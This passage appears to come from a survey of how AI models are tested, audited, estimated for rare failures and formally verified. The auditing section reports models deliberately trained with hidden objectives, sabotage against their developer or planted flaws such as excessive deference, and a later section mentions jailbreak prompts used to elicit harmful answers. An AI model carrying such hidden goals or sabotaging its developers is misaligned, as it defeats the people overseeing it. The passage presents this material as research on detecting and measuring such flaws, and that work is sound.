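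*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether a short text implied that a man was performing. It answered "neutral", which was right because he might have been playing at home. After a paraphrase that should not have changed the answer, it said the text did imply that he was performing. The contradiction alone shows that at least one of the answers is wrong.

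Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier work and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three models, all now old. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation. The table compares the results for paraphrasing with the datasets' answers.

| Answer to the original wording | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the dataset | 59% | 10% |
| Disagreed with the dataset | 24% | 7% |

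The relation flagged fewer than a quarter of the answers that disagreed with the dataset, because it does not flag a model that gives the same wrong answer to the original wording and the paraphrase. In another 10% of tests, the original answer agreed with the dataset, so a test on the original wording alone would have missed the possible problem that the paraphrase exposed.

Cho and colleagues checked 937 broken relations by hand and found that about 60% were real failures. The rest were false alarms, for example because the paraphrase had changed the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing program, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

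The program also had to decide whether two free-text answers agreed, since they can mean the same thing in different words. It used a small language model to score their similarity and treated a score above 0.8 as agreement. A different threshold would have produced different failures. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score in effect becomes part of the test.

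These tests raise false alarms, but they are easy to repeat because testers can use one relation to check millions of input pairs without any labels. Terragni recommends running the same tests whenever the model or its instructions change and checking whether the failure rate changes. A sudden rise would be informative even if many individual reports were false.

An influential early system, CheckList, combined such relations with simple questions whose answers were known. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) used it to test commercial programs that rate text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not affect the rating, but it changed Google's rating in 20.8% of tests. Adding an insult should never make a tweet's rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of tests. In a separate study, the team behind a commercial product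 used CheckList to find new faults in a model it had already tested extensively.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

CheckList's users had to think of each kind of test themselves. If a simulator can measure how close a system came to failing, a program can use that measurement to search for failures automatically. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to test prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They could not see the system's internal state, but the search needs only a simulator, so it can test a learned model in the same way.

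The simulator's state includes each aircraft's position, speed and heading. The disturbances are the events that chance decides, which here means how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. A statistical model based on radar records gives the probability of each disturbance. Normally the simulator draws disturbances at random, but in adaptive stress testing a learning program chooses them and receives a reward:

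- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed bonus at the end if the aircraft have a near-collision, meaning that they come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- −d at the end if they do not, where d is the smallest distance between them

The logarithms make the program prefer likely failures. Suppose two simulated flights both end in a near-collision after three disturbances. In the first flight, the disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the logarithms of these add up to −4.6. In the second, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the sum is −3.0, so the second flight earns the higher reward. Without this term, the search could fill its results with very unlikely failures, such as a car crashing because an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Engineers learn little from such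 a crash because almost any car would fail to avoid it.

The program uses the distance d to search toward a failure before it has found one. A miss by 300 feet scores better than an equally likely miss by 800 feet.

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. With three aircraft, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Random simulation of the two-aircraft situations found none in the same computing time.

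In one of the two-aircraft cases, ACAS X issued a climb instruction to the higher aircraft. Pilots in the simulator take five seconds to respond, and by then the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the one told to climb started from below the other. ACAS X coordinates instructions between pairs of aircraft, and in rare cases involving three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and were left flying towards each other at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this second fault and were working on it.

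Other failures reflected flaws in the simulator more than flaws in ACAS X. In some, a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Real pilots would usually have received a traffic alert well before then, but the simulator did not model the effect of these alerts. Someone who knew how pilots behave had to decide which near-collisions were worth fixing.

### How ProbeLLM divides its effort

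A language model's answer to most questions is simply right or wrong, so there is no measure like distance to a collision to show how close it came to failing. A search can still find which kinds of question tend to produce wrong answers. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this with two search trees. The program uses the "Macro" tree to look for new topics on which the model fails, and the "Micro" tree to try variations of questions it has already asked, to see whether a failure belongs to a pattern.

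Each node in a tree is a question that the program has already asked. To choose the next branch, the program scores each one by its failure rate so far, plus a bonus that is larger for branches it has rarely tried. Lakkaraju and colleagues use nearly the same score.

The program first uses the score to choose between the two trees. Suppose Macro has produced 4 failures from 10 questions and Micro has produced 24 from 40. The program may choose Macro despite its lower failure rate, because 10 questions are weak evidence. It then follows the highest-scoring branches down that tree until it reaches a question with room for another follow-up.

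A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes the new question. For Macro, it receives typical examples of the topics covered so far and must choose a different topic. For Micro, it changes a detail of the existing question, such as a name or a property. It can run Python code and search the web to write the question and establish the right answer. GPT-5.2 then compares the tested model's reply with this reference answer.

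Finally, the program groups the failures. A language model first describes what went wrong in each reply, because grouping by question alone would mostly sort the failures by subject. The program then turns each question and its description into a single vector and looks for dense clusters, much as in slice discovery. To name a cluster, the program shows a language model some typical failures, some from the edge of the cluster, and similar questions that the tested model got right. The correct answers help keep the cluster's description from becoming too broad.

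### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues compared the clusters from their search with clusters of the same models' errors on existing benchmarks:

| Tested model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

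The search produced more and smaller clusters. When the researchers pooled equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained failures from both, so many of the search's clusters were new. The additional clusters may not all be separate weaknesses, because Macro is designed to spread its questions over different topics, which would scatter the failures even if they had a common cause. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no cluster.

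GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75% of the generated questions wrong on average, and GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong. These are not error rates for ordinary use, because the program keeps returning to the kinds of question that the model gets wrong.

Some of the failures probably come from mistakes in the reference answers. Five people checked a sample of the questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with every verdict they checked on whether a reply matched the reference, but a correct reply can still be marked as a failure if the reference is wrong. If 6.4% of all questions had a wrong reference and GPT-5.2 answered each of those correctly, they would account for about a fifth of its recorded failures.

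Which model wrote the questions also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 got 32% of the questions wrong when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. Llama is a much weaker model than Claude. It may have written questions that GPT-5.2 finds hard, or it may have written more questions with faulty answers. The error rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Agents that audit other models

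ProbeLLM works only on questions with a definite answer. To check for tendencies that no answer key covers, such as flattering users, developers increasingly use auditing agents. These are language models that plan their own investigations, talk to the model under test and report what they find. To measure how well an agent does, researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether the agent detects it.

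*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents developed by Anthropic. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Another agent looks for worrying behaviour without being told what to expect, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. Its lower success rate is unsurprising, since a behaviour is much easier to find when the agent knows what to look for.

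A more recent result looks better but covers fewer models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and raised no false alarms about two harmless models. However, a method that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

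A flaw is harder to find when direct questions to the model do not reveal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours of this kind, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation. Researchers can use it to compare auditing tools on the same known flaws.

### What access to internal activity adds

The searches described so far rely on what a system does, but someone with access to a model's internal activity may also see how close it came to doing something else. Suppose a model gives two right answers, one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99.9%. The answers look equally good from outside, but a small change to the question is more likely to cause a failure in the first case. A search can use this probability as a guide, just as it can use the distance between aircraft. Interpretability tools, which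 translate parts of the internal activity into terms people can understand, can also give an auditor ideas that conversation with the model would not.

The third agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* has such tools. Anthropic tested it on an auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which the player has to discover an objective secretly trained into a model. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures are for the agent with all its tools, so they do not show how much the internal access contributed.

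Human teams played the same game earlier, and three of the four found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the other three also had its weights and training data. This suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the help came from the weights and how much from the training data.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

Developers often have an older version of a model, which can serve as a reference when no answer key exists. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with its predecessor this way, by rewarding the search for near-collisions that happened with one system but not the other. ACAS X was safer overall, but from 2,700 starting situations they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. A search in the opposite direction found 22 in which only the older system failed.

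Differences between two language models are harder to define, because both may give long and acceptable answers to the same question. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a program propose the differences and then test them:

1. Collect prompts, sort them into groups on similar subjects and have both models answer them.
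2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Show the description to another language model, together with a new answer from one of the two models, and ask which model the answer fits better.
4. Accept the description only if these judgments are better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

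The researchers can check the judge's choices in this procedure because they know which model wrote each answer. A convincing but wrong description will usually not help the judge tell the models apart. The correction limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to 5%.

The researchers first tried the method on known differences by instructing one copy of a model to adopt a character trait. They did this four times for each of 36 traits. In every run, at least one accepted description identified the trait, even though the prompts in its group were about something else. They then examined three real changes to models. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs.

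| Change to the model | Statements about character and values | Sentence openings about people and groups | Questions about misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 | 25 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 | 37 of 50 | 13 of 15 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 | 1 of 15 |

The ten edits were meant to change only ten facts, but the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had probably affected unrelated answers. The model had also become more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" had shown almost no change.

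The model that had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter more often left sentences about other people unfinished or completed them with false statements. This effect was mild, and the prompts about character and values did not reveal it, so a developer who used only those prompts would have found no side effects.

The method finds differences, but someone still has to decide which are failures. It also cannot detect an error that both versions make. A description that combines several traits can pass the test even if some of them are wrong. Pope and colleagues add that the method may miss rare failures because it compares typical answers.

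### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 situations with two aircraft, Lee and colleagues found no near-collision. They could not tell whether none was possible or whether the search had missed one. More computing time can help, and their search found more near-collisions the longer it ran.

However much computing it uses, a search cannot find a failure on an input it cannot propose. In the ACAS X simulations, the aircraft had perfect sensors and the pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, so the search could never find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the system. ProbeLLM can test only topics that its question writer can produce or that a web search happens to turn up.

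A search also reports only the failures that its judge recognises. Suppose that each run has a 10% chance of producing an input that triggers a certain blind spot, and that the judge recognises half of the resulting failures. One run then has a 5% chance of reporting the blind spot, and 20 independent runs have a 64% chance. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model, the chance is zero however many runs there are. This is a particular risk when one language model does several of the jobs. In ProbeLLM's main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, described the errors and judged the replies. A judge from another company would reduce the risk only partly, since models from different companies share many errors.

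These limits apply to flaws that arise by accident. If someone has planted a flaw deliberately, detecting it can be computationally infeasible.

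## How likely is a failure that no test has shown?

A model may still fail occasionally in use even when no search or test has found a failure. Rare-event estimation means working out how often. With ordinary random tests, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but making that limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Newer methods, which choose their inputs deliberately or use the model's internal activity, can estimate probabilities of around one in a billion, though so far only in very small models.

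### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a random input with probability p. The chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is about 2.996, p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

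After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail as often as once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, it would fail a million times in a billion uses.

A model with a failure rate above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the failure rate is below the limit also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

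The rule holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. Asking 300 questions ten times each does not amount to 3,000 independent tests, because a model's errors tend to recur on the same questions. If they always did, the limit would be one in 100. The judge must also detect every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles.

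The model must also stay the same, so a developer who repairs it after a failure has to start counting again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The rule also doesn't hold if the developer picks a model because its test was clean. If 20 versions of a model each fail on average once in 1,000 uses, the chance that at least one passes 3,000 tests without a failure is about 64%.

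### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

The same formula gives the distance self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, using a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for American drivers at the time. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they meet this target. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years.

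Cars that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and cars ten times safer would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing it by causing a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety.

Aircraft software has to meet stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. It would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. They would have to run the copies for about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system met its target.

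This target is reasonable because many aircraft fly for many years. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how one program improved over successive repairs. Its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

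Testing is more practical for a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same target after about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the test can be trusted, including the program that decides which outputs are correct.

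### What other evidence can add

An engineer usually has evidence about a system besides its test results, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the test results. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has no faults and a 50% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the probability that it has no faults rises to 95%. If the alternative is instead that the program fails once in a million uses, the same tests leave the probability at about 50%, because a program with such a rare fault would almost certainly pass them.

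Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper works through the case of an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure, must practically believe beforehand that it will.

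That belief needs its own evidence, and a developer's record provides less than one might expect. If all ten earlier projects succeeded and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%.

The structure of a system can support a stronger claim. Suppose a system fails only if two programs both fail. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, the system fails once in 100 million. But experiments with programs written by separate teams found that they failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Different language models share errors in the same way.

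Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, build on an argument by Littlewood and John Rushby that does not require anyone to measure this dependence. Program A is highly reliable, and program B is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. For example, A could be a learned model and B a small conventional program that blocks unsafe outputs. The system can fail only if A fails and B has a fault, so

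P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

If A fails once in 10,000 uses and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault, the system fails at most once in a million uses. This bound holds even if both programs fail on the same inputs, as long as the chance of a fault in B does not depend on how often A fails.

Other authors have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In 2011 the two replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

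### Making rare failures more common

A set of random tests with no failures gives the same upper limit on the probability of failure whether the true value is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that could distinguish such cases. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random input, scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and outputs the token with the highest score, a rule called argmax. The rare event was the model outputting one particular token. Such an output need not be harmful, but a program can recognise it without error.

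To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on eight kinds of random input, such as English words or fragments of computer code, using 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) of each kind. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods under test could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. With that many runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 22,000 on the probability of any token that never appears.

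One of the methods, importance sampling, draws test inputs from a new distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the normal probability of input x and q(x) its probability in the new distribution. Let f(x) be 1 if the event occurs on x and 0 if it does not. Then:

P(event) = average of f(x) × p(x)/q(x), over inputs drawn from q

Take the earlier model that compares two 32-bit numbers and fails only on ties. A tester could make half of the test pairs ties. Each tie would then turn up about 2³¹ times as often as normal, so each failure should count as only 2⁻³¹ of a failure. If 500 of 1,000 test pairs are ties and the model gets them all wrong, the estimate is

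500 × 2⁻³¹ / 1,000 = 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion

This is exactly right, and the tester needed only 1,000 pairs instead of billions.

The tester in this example already suspected ties. A new distribution that hardly ever includes the failing inputs will probably produce an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore used the model's internal calculations to choose the distribution. Their first method estimates how much each input token raises the target token's score, and makes the tokens that raise it more common. It treats each position separately. The second method changes whole inputs one token at a time, so it can also detect combinations that matter, such as a requirement that the last two tokens match. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second did better on the larger ones.

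### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, and sometimes this is too hard. Activation extrapolation estimates the probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton's main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs, and each time record the internal vector from which it calculates the tokens' scores.
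2. Split each vector into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial vectors.
4. Count the share of artificial vectors that would put the target token on top.

With 65,536 runs, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. Suppose the target token ranks first only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is large on one input in 10,000. In 65,536 runs, each part would be large six or seven times, but the two would probably never be large in the same run. Both would be large in about 43 of the artificial vectors, or one in 100 million.

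That estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. If the first part is never large when the second is, the event cannot happen, so the estimate is wrong. Wu and Hilton choose the parts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both versions of importance sampling beat this method. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

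Importance sampling would lose its advantage if nobody could find the inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 binary digits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, but estimating the string's probability is easy because all strings are about equally likely. If someone planted a flaw that appears only for one of these strings, a search would practically never trigger it, but a method based on how the function works could still estimate the flaw's probability.

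### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of 0.1 once the previous stage has occurred, the rare event has a probability of 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. Estimating all nine stage probabilities takes only a modest number of samples.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to internal vectors, using Wu and Hilton's models and data. They score each vector by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest competitor. In outline:

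1. Start with many typical vectors.
2. Set a threshold that only some of them reach, for example the best tenth, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors and move the copies slightly at random, rejecting any move that takes a vector below the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold and repeat, until the target token comes out on top.

Working with vectors lets the method make small changes, whereas the smallest change to a text replaces a whole token. But some of the vectors it reaches may not correspond to any text. The method also needs a description of typical vectors. The one Parulekar and Liu use treats the coordinates of a suitably rescaled vector as independent, so the method relies on an independence assumption too, though a different one.

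Which method is best depends on what an underestimate costs. Let r be the true probability divided by the estimate. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the penalty

r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low (r = 10) has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high (r = 0.1) has a penalty of 1.4. Activation extrapolation beat multilevel splitting under this penalty because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, multilevel splitting had the best results on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer estimates that are too high, but one who has to investigate every alarm may not.

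Importance sampling did worse here than in the original comparison because it often returned zero for the rarest tokens. In the original comparison, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. Someone estimating the probability of an unknown failure can't make this adjustment, because they don't have the true probabilities.

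The "true" probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability is typically off by about half. All of these results also come from models with at most four layers, random inputs and single-token events. Parulekar and Liu report that other researchers have since estimated the probabilities of rare events without sampling, but in networks with random weights instead of trained ones.

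### Rare answers to a single prompt

A chatbot can answer the same prompt harmlessly a thousand times and then give a harmful answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer by generating more continuations of the partial answers that seem more likely to lead to one.

Suppose the model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. The method sorts them into two groups, and one answer is alone in the group that looks more likely to turn harmful. The method then redraws the answers so that each group has 50, keeping each group's total weight the same. The 50 ordinary answers now have a weight of 0.99/50 = 0.0198 each, and the 50 copies of the unusual one have a weight of 0.01/50 = 0.0002 each. The model continues all 100 separately. If five of the copies and none of the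 others turn harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0002, or one in 1,000. In practice, the method regroups the answers many times before they are complete.

The estimate is correct on average, however the method forms the groups, but poor groups make it vary widely from run to run. The most successful versions group answers first by the model's internal activity and later by a harmfulness score, because a half-written answer may not look harmful yet.

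The researchers tested the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, a toxicity classifier flagged 13 of about a million ordinarily sampled stories, or roughly one in 80,000. The two best versions of the method used 14,336 stories per run, and their average estimates over 40 runs were within 5% of this figure. Ordinary sampling with the same number of stories would find no toxic story in about 84% of runs, while these versions estimated a probability of zero in only 3% to 6%. But single runs were still unreliable, with a standard deviation about 1.6 times the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

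They also tried it on larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using prompts meant to get past its safety training. The table shows three kinds of harmful answer, each tested in five runs of 1,024 answers. The spread is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points. The last column shows the calculated result for ordinary sampling with the same number of answers.

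| Kind of answer | Rate in 10,000 ordinary answers | Average estimate | Spread | Expected spread, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The estimates were more accurate than those of two earlier methods that steer the model towards harmful answers. But the method seemed better than ordinary sampling only for the rarest kind of answer, and five runs give only a rough measure of the spread. None of these answers was rare enough to show how well the method handles a one-in-a-million failure in a model of this size.

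The weighted ensemble method also has an advantage when people change the definition of a failure after sampling. In one test, the researchers generated stories and then lowered the threshold for calling one toxic, which made toxic stories more than six times as common. When the researchers reused the old samples, the two steering methods' estimates were off by about 60%, because those methods had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Estimates from most versions of the weighted ensemble method were off by 1% to 2%.

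### Forecasting the riskiest of many prompts

A deployed model may receive a million times as many prompts as its developers tested, and the riskiest of them will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however tiny, that a single answer shows an unwanted behaviour. They look at how this probability rises among the riskiest prompts.

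Let p(n) be the probability that the riskiest one in n prompts reach or exceed. The forecasting rule, which comes from the statistics of extreme values, is

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k)

The researchers fit C and k to the ten riskiest test prompts. As a simplified example, suppose one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. The exponent halves each time n grows tenfold, so the rule predicts 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, for one prompt in 10,000 and 10^(−0.75), or about 18%, for one in 100,000.

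Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the rule on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts.

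Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the rule correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce the term more than half the time.

A developer also has to consider the moderately risky prompts, because small probabilities add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues can forecast this total risk with the same rule, but they checked their forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, with new prompts from the same source.

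### When the inputs change

Every estimate in this section applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If a new distribution makes each failing input at most k times as likely as before, the reweighting formula for importance sampling implies that the failure probability rises by at most a factor of k. For ordinary changes in use, k may be small. But someone who knows a failing input can submit it on purpose, which makes failure certain even if its probability was one in a billion under the original distribution.

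Wu and Hilton suggest estimating failures on a very broad distribution that gives some probability to every input the model might meet. Suppose this distribution gives each input at least a millionth of the probability it will have in use. The failure rate in use can then be at most a million times the estimate. To keep the rate in use below one in 1,000, the developer would need an estimate below one in a billion. Such small probabilities therefore matter even to people who could tolerate a much higher failure rate. The definition of failure would also have to be strict, since a model that receives so many strange inputs will produce some bad outputs by accident.

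### Training a model to lower the estimate

If a developer can calculate a failure probability from a model's weights, they can train the model to reduce that probability. When they use importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, so adversarial training is a special case of this method.

Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate of the failure probability even when nobody has found a failing input, so training a model to lower that estimate could reduce failures that no search has reached. Wu and Hilton propose this as a reason to improve such methods, although importance sampling was more accurate in their experiments and they did not try the training. The model might instead learn to violate the independence assumption, which would lower the estimate without making failure less likely.

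## When can a model's answers be proved correct?

Tests and estimates always leave some chance of failure. A proof can remove it if someone has stated precisely what counts as a correct output. Some proofs show that a model is right on every input in a stated set. So far, researchers have managed this mainly for small networks or narrow sets of inputs. Other proofs show that a single answer is correct. These already work for very difficult mathematics and large pieces of software, but they guarantee nothing about the model's next answer.

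### Checking every input

The simplest way to prove a model's answers correct is to run it on every valid input. Interpretability researchers often study small networks that add two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock. Each number has 113 possible values, so a computer can quickly check all 113² = 12,769 pairs. If every answer is right, the network's worst-case error is zero.

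There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion pairs a second, checking them all would take about 585 years.

Where exhaustive checking is possible, its advantage over cleverer proofs is that it tests the program as it actually runs, including any rounding errors, and requires no knowledge of how the network works.

### Reasoning about ranges of inputs

When there are too many inputs to list, a verification program can reason about a whole range of them at once. Most networks combine weighted sums with a simple function such as relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1:

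y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5)

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. The crudest method bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between −0.5 and 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. y cannot actually reach 1, because x would have to be 1 in the first term and at most 0.5 in the second, and both terms use the same x.

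A better method splits the range at 0.5, where the second relu switches on, and keeps x as a symbol:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second term is 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Together, the two cases give the true range, 0 to 0.5, which proves the specification. Splitting alone would not be enough, because with separate intervals the upper half of the range would still allow any y from 0 to 1.

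Each relu can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs therefore avoid splitting where they can. A common technique replaces each relu with a straight line above it and another below it. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, relu(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.25 and at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1. With z = x − 0.5, this gives

0.5x ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

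If α is 1, the upper limit is 0.5 for every x, so a good choice of line proves the specification without any splitting. Setting α to 0 instead raises the limit to 1, which proves nothing useful. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer, and a program usually has to search for good lines and split some cases. It then finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

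### From collision avoidance to larger networks

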